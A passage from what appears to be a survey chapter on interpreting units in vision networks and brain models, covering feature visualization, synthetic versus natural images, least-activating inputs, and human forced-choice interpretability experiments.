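A synthetic image is usually hard to check because nobody knows what the unit really responds to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) examines a case where much of this is known. The network, TRIBE v2, predicts how strongly about 20,000 points on the surface of the human brain respond to a video, and decades of neuroscience have established what many regions of that surface respond to most strongly. For each of seven visual regions, Bladon and Bent optimised a still image to raise the region's predicted activation relative to the rest of the surface. They did not use a generator, because a face drawn by a network trained to draw faces would be poor evidence about the brain region.

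They ran the optimisation five times per region. The images for the early visual areas contained small oriented edges, as Hubel and Wiesel's work would suggest, and the patterns grew larger and more complex for later areas. The images for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, contained eyes, noses and mouths. For a region that responds to motion, the optimisation produced still images with streaks like those in a photograph of a speeding car. The results were less successful for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings. Its images were fields of parallel lines, and someone who did not already know its preference would be unlikely to guess it from them.

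No one would mistake the optimised image for a photograph, but its predicted activation in the model's face area was 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing, so the four-to-one ratio between the optimised image and the photograph is a rough guide.

The most recognisable face, with a well-defined eye, brow, nose and mouth, had a lower activation than another image for the same region. Similarly, when Bladon and Bent let the optimiser use colour, the activation rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, and the face gained an overlay of fine pink and teal texture. They therefore recommend looking at several runs to choose an example, instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This is a sensible way to get an idea of what a region might respond to most strongly, but it is weaker as a test because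 someone who expects a face can pick the run that looks most like one.

All these results concern TRIBE v2, and nobody in the study showed the images to people in a scanner.

### Does the network process synthetic images like photographs?

If an image activates a "cat" unit through a different set of earlier units than photographs of cats do, it reveals little about how the network recognises cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured how far this happens in Inception-V1, the network Olah and colleagues had used for their pictures. They chose output units because each stands for one class, so the right answer is known. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to make ten synthetic images for each of ten randomly chosen classes.

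They then compared activations in every layer. For each pair of images, they computed the Spearman correlation, which is high if the units that rank highest on one image also rank highest on the other. Two photographs from the same class gave an upper reference point, and two photographs from different classes gave a lower one. The similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its class went on a scale between the two:

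(synthetic to same class − different classes) / (same class − different classes).

Suppose the activations in some layer correlate at 0.50 for two cat photographs and at 0.30 for a cat and an aeroplane. If a synthetic cat correlates with the cat photographs at 0.32, its normalised similarity is (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

The normalised similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and increased only in the last third. In those first two thirds, synthetic cats resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes did. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

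Differences in the earliest layers are a minor concern, because a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in colour and fine texture. Differences in the middle layers matter more, because researchers had described those layers as responding to parts of objects, based partly on constructed images.

To test whether any unusual image would do badly in this comparison, Geirhos and colleagues repeated it with two other photograph collections. One contained new pictures of the ImageNet classes, and the other contained only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object within these collections were still much more similar to each other than the synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

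Optimisation is meant to isolate what a unit responds to, and this might account for some of the gap. Photographs of the same class often share a background, such as water around a boat, which an image isolating the boat would lack. That could lower the similarity somewhat, but it hardly explains a value near zero over most of the network. The study also covers only the output units of one network, with one visualisation method, and MACO's constraint might have produced a different curve.

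Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images mislead, while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. They conclude that an outside auditor should not rely on such images. For other purposes, they recommend using the images to suggest hypotheses, which should then be tested by other means.

### What a maximum can establish

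The same paper analyses what a viewer could learn about a unit from its extremes, even with a perfect optimiser. It treats the unit as a function *f* that takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values, and has to predict *f(x)* for other images.

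If you ignore the pictures and always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activation, you are never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any function and any rule for turning the extremes into predictions, there is another function of the same type, with the same extremes, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

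A two-pixel image shows why. Suppose unit A's activation equals the brightness of the left pixel, and unit B's equals 1 minus the brightness of the right pixel. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark, and their minimum of 0 when the left is dark and the right is bright. When both pixels are bright, unit A's activation is 1 and unit B's is 0, so any single prediction based on those two extreme images is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units. As with the bird and the branch, the maximal image contains two properties and does not show which one matters.

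The theorem holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks that minimise their training error, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that never change direction. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error drops from a half to a quarter of the range. In most of these cases, the viewer cannot tell with certainty whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The viewer can reliably predict the activation if the function is constant, or if it is a straight line and the input is a single number. There is a partial exception if the viewer knows that the activation can only change slowly as the image changes.

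These are worst-case results. A rule fails if it is badly wrong about even one image, which can be any arrangement of pixels, including static. The theorem also assumes that the viewer knows only the type of function and its two extremes, whereas researchers usually know what the network learned from and look at several images per unit. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding that people can predict activations from synthetic images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues do not establish how often ordinary training produces units for which the extremes are misleading.

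Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem applies to displays of the highest-ranking photographs as well as to synthetic images, because two functions can share their top ten inputs and differ almost everywhere else. Real photographs pass the layer-by-layer test, but only because they are photographs.

### Networks that are easier to visualise

One way to deal with the problem that a unit could be almost any function is to build networks whose units can compute only a limited range of functions. Suppose a unit is linear, so that its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, *a(x)* = *w*·*x*, and the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, weighted by *λ*. If the pixel values have no limits, the maximum is at *x\** = *w*/(2*λ*). The synthetic image is then a picture of the unit's weights, and anyone who has it can calculate the activation on every other image. A penalty also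 separates the two-pixel units. It turns off any pixel that does not raise the activation, so unit A gets a bright left pixel and unit B gets a dark image.

Units deep inside a real network are far from linear, but some may be closer to linear than others. To test whether those units are easier to interpret, Geirhos and colleagues took 84 units of Inception-V1 whose interpretability to people had been measured in an earlier experiment. They started the optimisation from each unit's top photographs and recorded how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next, which for a linear unit would be not at all. Units whose gradient changed direction less over the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps. Another measure of linearity, how far the optimisation deviated from a straight path,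 had practically no correlation with interpretability (0.02).

Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary. They suggest a stronger test for future work, which is to train networks with more linear units and see whether the networks' synthetic images become more reliable.

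## What the least activating inputs add

Many displays show only the inputs that activate a unit most, although the same ranking also gives those that activate it least. These need more careful interpretation because low activation means different things for different units.

### What is at the bottom of a ranking

When an axis has both positive and negative scores, the lowest-scoring inputs show what its negative end represents. In the invented table of four photographs, the car scores highest on the second mixed direction, the horse lowest, and the beach closest to zero. The horse is as much an example of what the axis measures as the car is. Reversing the direction's sign would swap the two ends but leave the axis unchanged. A later section explains why principal components are axes of this kind.

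A neuron's least activating inputs depend on whether the researcher measures its value before or after the nonlinear function, which often sets negative values to zero. Suppose a neuron adds 2 if a picture contains wheels and subtracts 3 if it contains fur. Before the nonlinearity, a car gives 2, a beach 0 and a cat −3, so the least activating inputs show that fur suppresses the neuron. After it, the cat and the beach both give 0, so the researcher can't tell from these values which picture suppresses the neuron and which is irrelevant to it.

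Most units of a sparse autoencoder are zero on almost every input, so nearly all inputs tie for last place in their rankings. The Arabic-script unit that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, can be active on at most about 0.16% of all tokens, which leaves more than 99.8 million tied at zero in a sample of 100 million. The "bottom 20" would be whichever of these the computer listed first. To learn something from inputs with zero activation, a researcher has to choose *matched negatives*, which are zero-activation inputs that resemble the top inputs.

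### How contrast removes explanations

Suppose the ten photographs that activate a unit most all show boats on water. The unit could be responding to boats, to water, or only to the two together. Of the 1,000 photographs in the collection, 90 show boats on water, 60 show water without boats, 10 show boats on land, and 840 show neither.

If the unit responds to boats, its activation is zero on the 900 photographs without one. Only 60 of those show water, so a random sample of ten has about a 50% chance of including any. The rest might show kitchens or dogs, and zero activation on a kitchen is consistent with the unit detecting boats, water, or only the two together. A lake without boats is more informative, because zero activation there shows that water alone is not enough to activate the unit. A boat on a trailer then separates the two remaining explanations, since it should activate a boat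 detector but not a unit that needs both boats and water.

Bottom inputs are therefore most useful when they share most of the top inputs' properties. They did not help interpret the two-pixel units in the previous section, because the image that activated those units least differed in both pixels from the image that activated them most.

Two real photographs never differ in just one respect. The lake without boats may also be darker than the top photographs, or have no people in it, so a single pair is weak evidence, and several pairs with different backgrounds are better. The low activation might also be caused by something in the lake photograph that suppresses the unit, rather than by the missing boat.

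### A test on photographs of birds and cars

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much bottom images help in predicting a unit's response to new photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, separately for four collections of photographs: two of bird species (NABirds and CUB), one of car models (Cars), and ImageNet, which covers objects of all kinds. For each model and collection, they excluded units that were almost never active, active too often, or too active on the background, then drew 1,000 of the remaining units at random.

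Each unit was tested on five pairs of photographs. In each pair, one photograph activated the unit strongly and the other less than 15% as much, even though the image model represented the two as more alike than 99% of random pairs. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model from OpenAI, was given examples for the unit and then tried to pick the photograph in each pair that activated the unit more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

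The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent for five kinds of evidence. "Description" is a sentence the same language model wrote after seeing the top images. "Edits" are altered versions of the top images, explained below.

| Collection and image model | Description | Top | Top + edits | Top + bottom | Top + bottom + edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
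| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Bottom images raised accuracy in all eight rows, by 3.9 to 6.9 points for birds and cars and by about 2 points for ImageNet. Gu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's broad categories make the right photograph easier to find even without bottom images. The content of the bottom images may also contribute to the difference. They were the images with the lowest activations, and for units this sparse many images probably tied at zero, which would make the choice among them arbitrary. An arbitrary image from a bird dataset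 still shows a bird, so it is a fairly well matched negative, while one from ImageNet could show something unrelated, such as a lorry.

The edits come from a method called RecSAEI, which changes a unit's activation and turns the result back into a picture. Both image models divide a photograph into square patches and represent each patch as a list of activations, *h*. The autoencoder gives the unit an activation *z* on that patch and a direction *w* in activation space. The method replaces *h* with

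*h′* = *h* + (*γ* − 1)*zw*.

With *γ* = 1, nothing changes. If *z* is 3, then *γ* = 2 adds 3*w* to the patch and *γ* = 0 subtracts 3*w*, which removes the unit's contribution. The method adds only this difference to the original activations, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the edit. It edits only the patches that account for most of the unit's activation, with a minimum of four, and the rest of the image model then processes the result. A decoder, a separate network trained to rebuild photographs from the model's activations, then generates the edited image.

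The photographs that activated one unit most showed birds with pale tail feathers. Even with the photographs that activated it least for comparison, the unit could have been responding to the tail's pose or prominence, or to birds in flight. Increasing the activation turned the tail a brighter white, which suggested that the unit was responding to colour.

Adding edits to the top and bottom images improved accuracy in seven of the eight rows, by up to 1.8 points. In the other row, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Sampling error could explain a difference that small, since each percentage has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points with 5,000 pairs. Adding edits to the top images alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, which sampling error is less likely to explain. In every row, adding bottom images to the top ones helped more than adding edits did, and bottom images,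 unlike edits, need no decoder.

The judge could have achieved high accuracy without identifying the property, by matching each test photograph to whichever set it resembled more. This shortcut also matters in experiments with people. Gu and colleagues checked for it on 200 NABirds units by having the language model summarise the evidence in one sentence and then judge from that sentence alone. Accuracy was 62.9% with sentences based on top images and 67.3% when bottom images were included. Much of the benefit of bottom images therefore remained when the evidence was put into words. Adding edits did not improve accuracy in this test (67.1%), but it raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when the judge saw the images themselves. Either the edits show differences that are hard to describe in a sentence, or they help the judge to match images by appearance.

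When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the image model, the unit's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The rate was 87.0% for units that summarise a whole photograph, which the researchers changed indirectly by editing the patch units that most influenced them.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study neurons whose activation falls when a concept appears in the image. They describe such a neuron as encoding the concept's absence. The neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and some other source of positive input to make it active when the concept is missing.

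When a neuron responds to the absence of a concept, its top inputs cannot show that concept, because they contain as little of it as possible. Viewers see only the source of the neuron's positive input and take that for the whole explanation. Hesse and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, which were irrelevant to the answer. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection from red and blue and a negative one from green. It looked like a detector for other colours because its top image patches showed pixels that were not green, while the green pixel appeared in its lowest patches.

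Their remedy is to look for inputs that minimise the neuron's activation, measured before the nonlinearity. Olah and colleagues had already made images this way, but Hesse and colleagues reinterpret them as showing what must be absent for the neuron to activate. They combine this with an attribution method applied to images that do not show the target. To explain a network's output for Irish setters, for example, one would take photographs of Sussex spaniels and mark the regions that lower the setter score, which photographs of setters would not contain.

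To test whether ordinary image classifiers use the absence of features, researchers took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel near the end of a network and pasted a small patch into a random corner. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. Patches from the channel's least activating images reduced it to 0.94, while patches from its most activating images raised it to 3.88. In ResNet-50, another classifier, the least activating patches reduced the average from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches reduced it to 0.16. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the least activating patches reduced the average from −0.14 to −0.24 and random patches reduced it to −0.18.

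Features of similar classes often suppressed channels that mattered for one class. One channel responded to border collies, and features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, lowered its activation. This makes sense for a classifier that has to tell over a hundred breeds apart, but Hesse and colleagues only examined the pattern by eye.

Overlooking how a network uses a missing feature can have practical consequences. In another experiment, the team added a colourful patch to every benign example in a set of skin lesion photographs and trained a network to classify them. The standard remedy penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, but the network could still treat a *missing* patch as evidence of malignancy. When they put patches on the malignant photographs instead, the network recognised only 17% of them. Penalising both kinds of evidence raised this to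 43%. On photographs without patches, it also raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on data without the bias.

A low activation can mean that a concept is present rather than that something is suppressing the neuron. Some nonlinear functions let negative values through, and a later layer can then use a strongly negative value as a sign of the concept. Hesse and colleagues point out that in that case we would have to swap the interpretations of the high and low images. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, describe a related "selectively off" unit in small networks that sorted artificial patterns into ten classes. Its activation is lower for every member of one class than for any other pattern, so its top inputs would come from the other nine classes.

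### Least exciting images in visual cortex

A living neuron cannot fire fewer than zero impulses, so it has a similar limit to a unit that sets negative values to zero. Suppression is visible only if the neuron is already firing at rest. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for suppression in two areas of the macaque brain, the primary visual cortex (V1) and V4, which responds to more complex shapes and textures. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response to a picture, then ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. They also started from noise and optimised images to produce the highest or lowest predicted response.

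The researchers concentrated on neurons that respond in a graded way to most pictures, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4. Many of these neurons fire at rest, so their firing rate can rise or fall. Each neuron's least activating photographs shared features, such as a particular texture or combination of colours. The researchers measured this similarity with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of similarity. A neuron's ten least activating images resembled each other about as much as its ten most activating ones. The least activating images were significantly more alike than random images for 281 of the 315 V1 neurons and all 168 V4 neurons.

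However, resemblance alone is weak evidence. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions also looked alike, and this study compared the images with random sets of images, not with the images that random directions activate most and least. The recordings offer better support. For each neuron, the team checked the recorded response to the test picture with the lowest predicted response. Graded neurons had generally fallen below their resting rate. For neurons that respond strongly to only a few pictures, the picture with the lowest prediction could rank almost anywhere in the recorded responses. Like sparse autoencoder units, these neurons respond almost equally weakly to many inputs.

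The least activating images also improved predictions. Karantzas and colleagues described each image by two numbers, its similarity to the neuron's most activating image and its similarity to the least activating one. For graded neurons in V4, these similarities explained an average of 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference images. Replacing only the least activating image lowered the percentage for graded neurons but made little difference for non-graded neurons.

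The most and least activating images were usually not obvious opposites. For example, the least activating images for a neuron that prefers one orientation did not consistently show the perpendicular orientation. The researchers saw no systematic relationship between the two sets of features, although they have not yet measured this. They also simulated two textbook types of V1 cell. For a *simple cell*, which responds to light and dark stripes in fixed places, the least activating images had the same orientation with the stripes shifted. For a *complex cell*, which responds wherever the stripes fall, the least activating images had nothing in common.

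Most of these results are predictions from the artificial networks. The team equalised the images' overall contrast, but they acknowledge that differences in effective contrast might still account for some of the suppression. They found similar patterns in mouse visual cortex.

### Clock towers in V1

Showing both poles of an axis does not guarantee a correct interpretation. In *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) analysed brain scans of eight people who had each viewed up to about 10,000 photographs. The scans measured activity in small cubes of tissue, each containing a great many neurons. They looked for perpendicular axes in the space of these measurements, much like principal components, but based on the part of the response that recurred when a person saw the same photograph again. For one person's primary visual cortex (V1),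 they showed the photographs with the most positive and most negative scores on ten of the axes.

Gauthaman and colleagues expect V1 to respond to simple features such as orientation, so they reject the seemingly obvious interpretation of some poles as representing kinds of objects. The second axis appeared sensitive to aeroplanes and trains, the third responded strongly to flowers in vases, and the fourth to buildings like clock towers. In this collection, however, simple features go along with particular objects. A clock tower, for instance, has long vertical edges.

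If the photographs at opposite ends of an axis differ in both objects and orientations, they can't show which of the two the axis encodes. Matched negatives could help, since tree trunks have vertical edges without a tower, and turning a photograph of a tower on its side keeps the tower but makes the edges horizontal. The researchers did not run such a test. They relied on what neuroscientists have learned about V1 since Hubel and Wiesel. Without that knowledge, "clock towers" would have been a natural label for the fourth axis, and nobody has comparable knowledge of most layers in an artificial network.

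The published display makes the mistake even easier. For licensing reasons, the researchers replaced the original photographs with synthetic ones generated from written captions. A caption such as "a clock tower beside a road" preserves the objects but not the exact angles of the edges, so the replacements are poor evidence about orientation. The researchers found no pattern they could interpret at either pole of the later axes in the display, such as the 256th and the 1,024th.

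They repeated the analysis for a much larger region, all the parts of visual cortex that responded to the photographs. The first axis separated photographs with people from those without. The preprint described this axis as encoding animacy, the difference between living and non-living things, while the published version of *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) refers to the presence of people. Photographs of animals without people would help to decide between the two labels.

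## Can people predict activations from the examples?

A display of top inputs explains a unit only if viewers can work out what the inputs have in common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 students to look at displays of neurons and autoencoder units and answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each one was interpretable. Such answers are weak evidence that the students understood the units, since they only record a feeling of understanding. In the BERT experiments, the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons.

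Predicting activations is a stricter test of whether people understand a unit. Someone who knows what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to an input they have not seen, and their prediction can be checked against the network's actual activation. The test also doesn't require defining interpretability in advance. Klindt and colleagues point out that nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so they measure interpretability through people's judgements instead.

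The usual experiment is a *forced-choice test*. A person sees example inputs for a unit and picks which of two new inputs activates it more. The unit's score is the percentage of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

### One trial

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the version that later studies of image networks adapted. In its standard layout, nine bottom images for a unit appear on one side of the screen and nine top images on the other, with two new photographs, the *queries*, between them. One query is among the 20 photographs in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set that activate the unit least. The other ranks between 91st and 110th from the top.

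The participant decides which query also activates the unit strongly and clicks a number next to it, from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). There is no time limit. After each answer, the screen shows which query was correct.

Suppose the top images show dogs' faces, the bottom images show plates of food, and the queries are a terrier and a salad. The terrier is the right answer, and almost everyone would choose it. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the trials easy by taking both queries from the extremes, because they wanted an upper limit on how much the images can help.

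The units were channels of Inception-V1, averaged over all positions. Their values were measured before the nonlinear function, so the bottom images show what lowers a unit's value and are not chosen arbitrarily from thousands of images with a value of zero.

### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested how much people learn from Olah and colleagues' synthetic images, using real photographs as a simple baseline. Ten people already familiar with image networks took part in the first experiment. The researchers drew 36 of its 45 units at random and picked the other nine because they looked interpretable. Participants scored close to 50% without any example images, 82% with synthetic images, and 92% with photographs. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and were more confident in those answers.

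The second experiment used 80 units and had 23 participants, of whom ten were experts and 13 had no experience of such networks. The experts did not do significantly better. This time the researchers also varied how many top and bottom images participants saw. Adding images raised accuracy more for photographs than for synthetic images. With one top image and no bottom images, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine top and nine bottom images, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

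Borowski and colleagues argue that photographs are the right queries to test because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, though this choice may give photographs an unfair advantage as examples. The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did, so they illustrate activation levels that no query reaches. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, at the activation level of the photographs, the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable.

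Before the trials, participants rated how well the synthetic images for three units explained a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. Borowski and colleagues had picked these units for being interpretable, but the ratings varied greatly from person to person and averaged near neutral. Synthetic images for other units still helped the same people answer well above chance. The researchers sometimes could not work out the answer themselves, and were surprised that participants had found the right query for certain units.

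Units that everyone got right tended to respond to clear parts of objects or to simple shapes. The hard units often had top images that looked very different from each other, or responded to small details such as eyes. For two units, nine of the ten participants were right with one kind of image but only four with the other, so a low score can reflect poor examples rather than an uninterpretable unit.

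### Right answers for the wrong reason

A participant can get every trial right with the wrong explanation of what a unit detects. For example, the top photographs for the unit in the previous section all show boats on water. If the queries are a yacht at sea and a kitchen, people who think the unit detects water will choose the yacht, and so will people who think it detects boats. High accuracy shows that the top inputs share a pattern people can recognise in new inputs, but not which part of that pattern raises the activation.

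Nor does it show that the network uses the unit, since a unit that all later layers ignore could score 100%.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) changed the task to test the first of these points. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit's response, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes that response.

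Each trial started from a photograph that strongly activated the unit. The researchers made two copies and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 image. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' faces, for instance, the right answer is the copy in which the face is still visible.

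The test used 18 units of Inception-V1, and 50 people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. They saw one of the following:

- nine synthetic images
- nine top photographs
- five top photographs and four synthetic images
- top photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no example images

None of the conditions included bottom images. People scored 60% without examples, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% or 67% in the three conditions with photographs. Only the condition without examples differed significantly from the rest, so synthetic images had no advantage over ordinary photographs, even in the task for which they should have been best.

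The score of 60% without examples is above chance because some answers are easy to guess. For example, a square that covers the main object is more likely to affect the activation than one that covers a patch of sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied region. With example images, people scored at most four points higher than either rule, though neither rule uses the examples.

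Carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' low scores. Two of the researchers did all the trials and scored only one to six points higher. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original test online with 260 people and nine units. Accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, so people recruited in the same way could evidently do well when matching whole photographs.

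The occlusion task is harder for reasons that have little to do with understanding, though. Both copies show the same scene, and the squares can overlap. For some photographs the two activations were close together, and accuracy tended to be higher when they were further apart. A square may also cover parts of several things at once, such as half of a dog's face and some of the grass. The displays gave people little help in predicting this kind of change, but a more precise intervention might have revealed more understanding.

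Better synthetic images might help as well. In the experiment described earlier, MACO images improved people's predictions on a version of the same task. Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people, who each did 57 trials after a short practice. Participants got no feedback during the main trials, so they could not learn the answers as they went. But the experiment tested output units, which may be easier to picture than units in the middle of a network.

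### Nine networks and no gain from scale

There were reasons to hope that larger networks, and networks trained on more data, would have more interpretable units. A network with more neurons might have less need to store several features on one neuron. Networks trained on more data also make decisions that are more like people's, so they might rely on features that people recognise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether scale helps, using the original task with nine top and nine bottom images.

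They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), with 6.8 million connection strengths, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. They drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did as well on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, as on any other network, and slightly worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Networks that classified images more accurately did not have more interpretable units. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in all seven networks tested with both. The researchers left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because there was no generally accepted way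 to make synthetic images for them.

The 80% accuracy depends on extreme queries. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same example images but took the queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the ranking instead of the very top, and from equally far above the bottom. Accuracy fell steeply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic images it dropped close to chance. The units that people had found easiest with extreme queries did not reliably stay easy.

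This matters for the claim that a unit's meaning holds over its whole range of activations. The researchers checked the distribution of activations for a sample of units and found a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of very strong activations that might represent something else, so the harder queries were probably not a different kind of input. Some of the drop is unavoidable. If a unit responds to stripes, two photographs with moderately different amounts of stripes are hard to rank by eye, even for someone who knows what the unit does.

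Participants also rated their confidence. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images.

All of this evidence comes from individual neurons or channels in image networks from roughly 2014 to 2022. The study assumes that features line up with single units, which superposition gives a reason to doubt. Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers so that others could build automated versions of the test. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) later presented an automated score for autoencoder units in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The next section covers scores of that kind.

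### Solving trials by elimination

After the first experiment, a few of Borowski and colleagues' participants mentioned a shortcut. If one query clearly belonged with the bottom images, they chose the other without needing to understand the top images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps.

They give the example of a unit whose bottom images show corn. When one of the queries also shows corn, the answer is obvious by elimination, although it is hard to say what the top images have in common. Elimination uses real information about the unit, since corn lowers its value, but not about what raises the value, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

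For the control, they took two networks from the 2023 study and replaced each unit's top images with images from the middle of its ranking, around position 25,000 of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about what activates the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both are significantly above chance, which is 50% and is where accuracy should have fallen if people had been relying on the top images.

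The shortcut helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, so their raw accuracies are not comparable. The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 is further above its new baseline, by more than 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

That reversal depends on correcting by subtraction, which is not the only option. Suppose people solve some trials by elimination and guess the rest. The control score of 60.0% for ResNet-50 then means that they solved 20% of the trials by elimination, because guessing on the other 80% adds 40 points. For ViT-B/32, the share is about 7%. To reach the published totals, people who saw the real top images must have got about 79% of the trials not solved by elimination right for ResNet-50 and 78% for ViT-B/32. This correction leaves the two networks practically tied.

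Either way, ResNet-50's published lead disappears, and other small differences between networks could disappear too. The larger finding still holds, because the real top images raised accuracy far above what elimination achieves.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that had no second option to rule out. They tested six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four are *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

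The researchers used units of sparse autoencoders, which they trained on each model's final layer, rather than neurons. (A later section covers human experiments that compare the two directly.) They picked one photograph for each of 559 broad classes and, for each photograph, the three units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction according to a gradient-based estimate. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different units per model. Earlier studies mostly drew units at random, so some may have had little effect on the output. This selection favours units that matter to a classifier, although the participants' answers provide no further evidence that the units matter.

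Every display had a synthetic MACO image, nine top photographs, and nine heatmaps showing where in those photographs the unit was active. There were no bottom images.

In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the unit would be active. Colin and colleagues call success at this *localizability*. To score a click, they took a heatmap of the new photograph and found the percentage of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one. They then rescaled it so that a click on a pixel of exactly average value would score 0.5. If *p* is the clicked pixel's rank as a fraction from 0 to 1, and *m* is the rank of the average value, the score is

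0.5 × *p*/*m* when *p* is below *m*, and

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

With this rescaling, a click must be more precise to get the same score when the target is small. Suppose a unit is active only on a small spot, so that 80% of the pixels lie below the average (*m* = 0.8). A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. For a unit whose activity is spread evenly enough that *m* = 0.5, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

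Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, which is only loosely true. Someone who clicked on pixels at random would average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.5 for the spread-out unit and 0.35 for the small spot. If anything, this puts models with small, concentrated spots at a disadvantage. People also tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and units chosen for their importance to a classifier probably often respond to that object. Testing a group that clicked without seeing the display would measure how much of the score comes from this habit, as the condition without examples did in the occlusion experiment.

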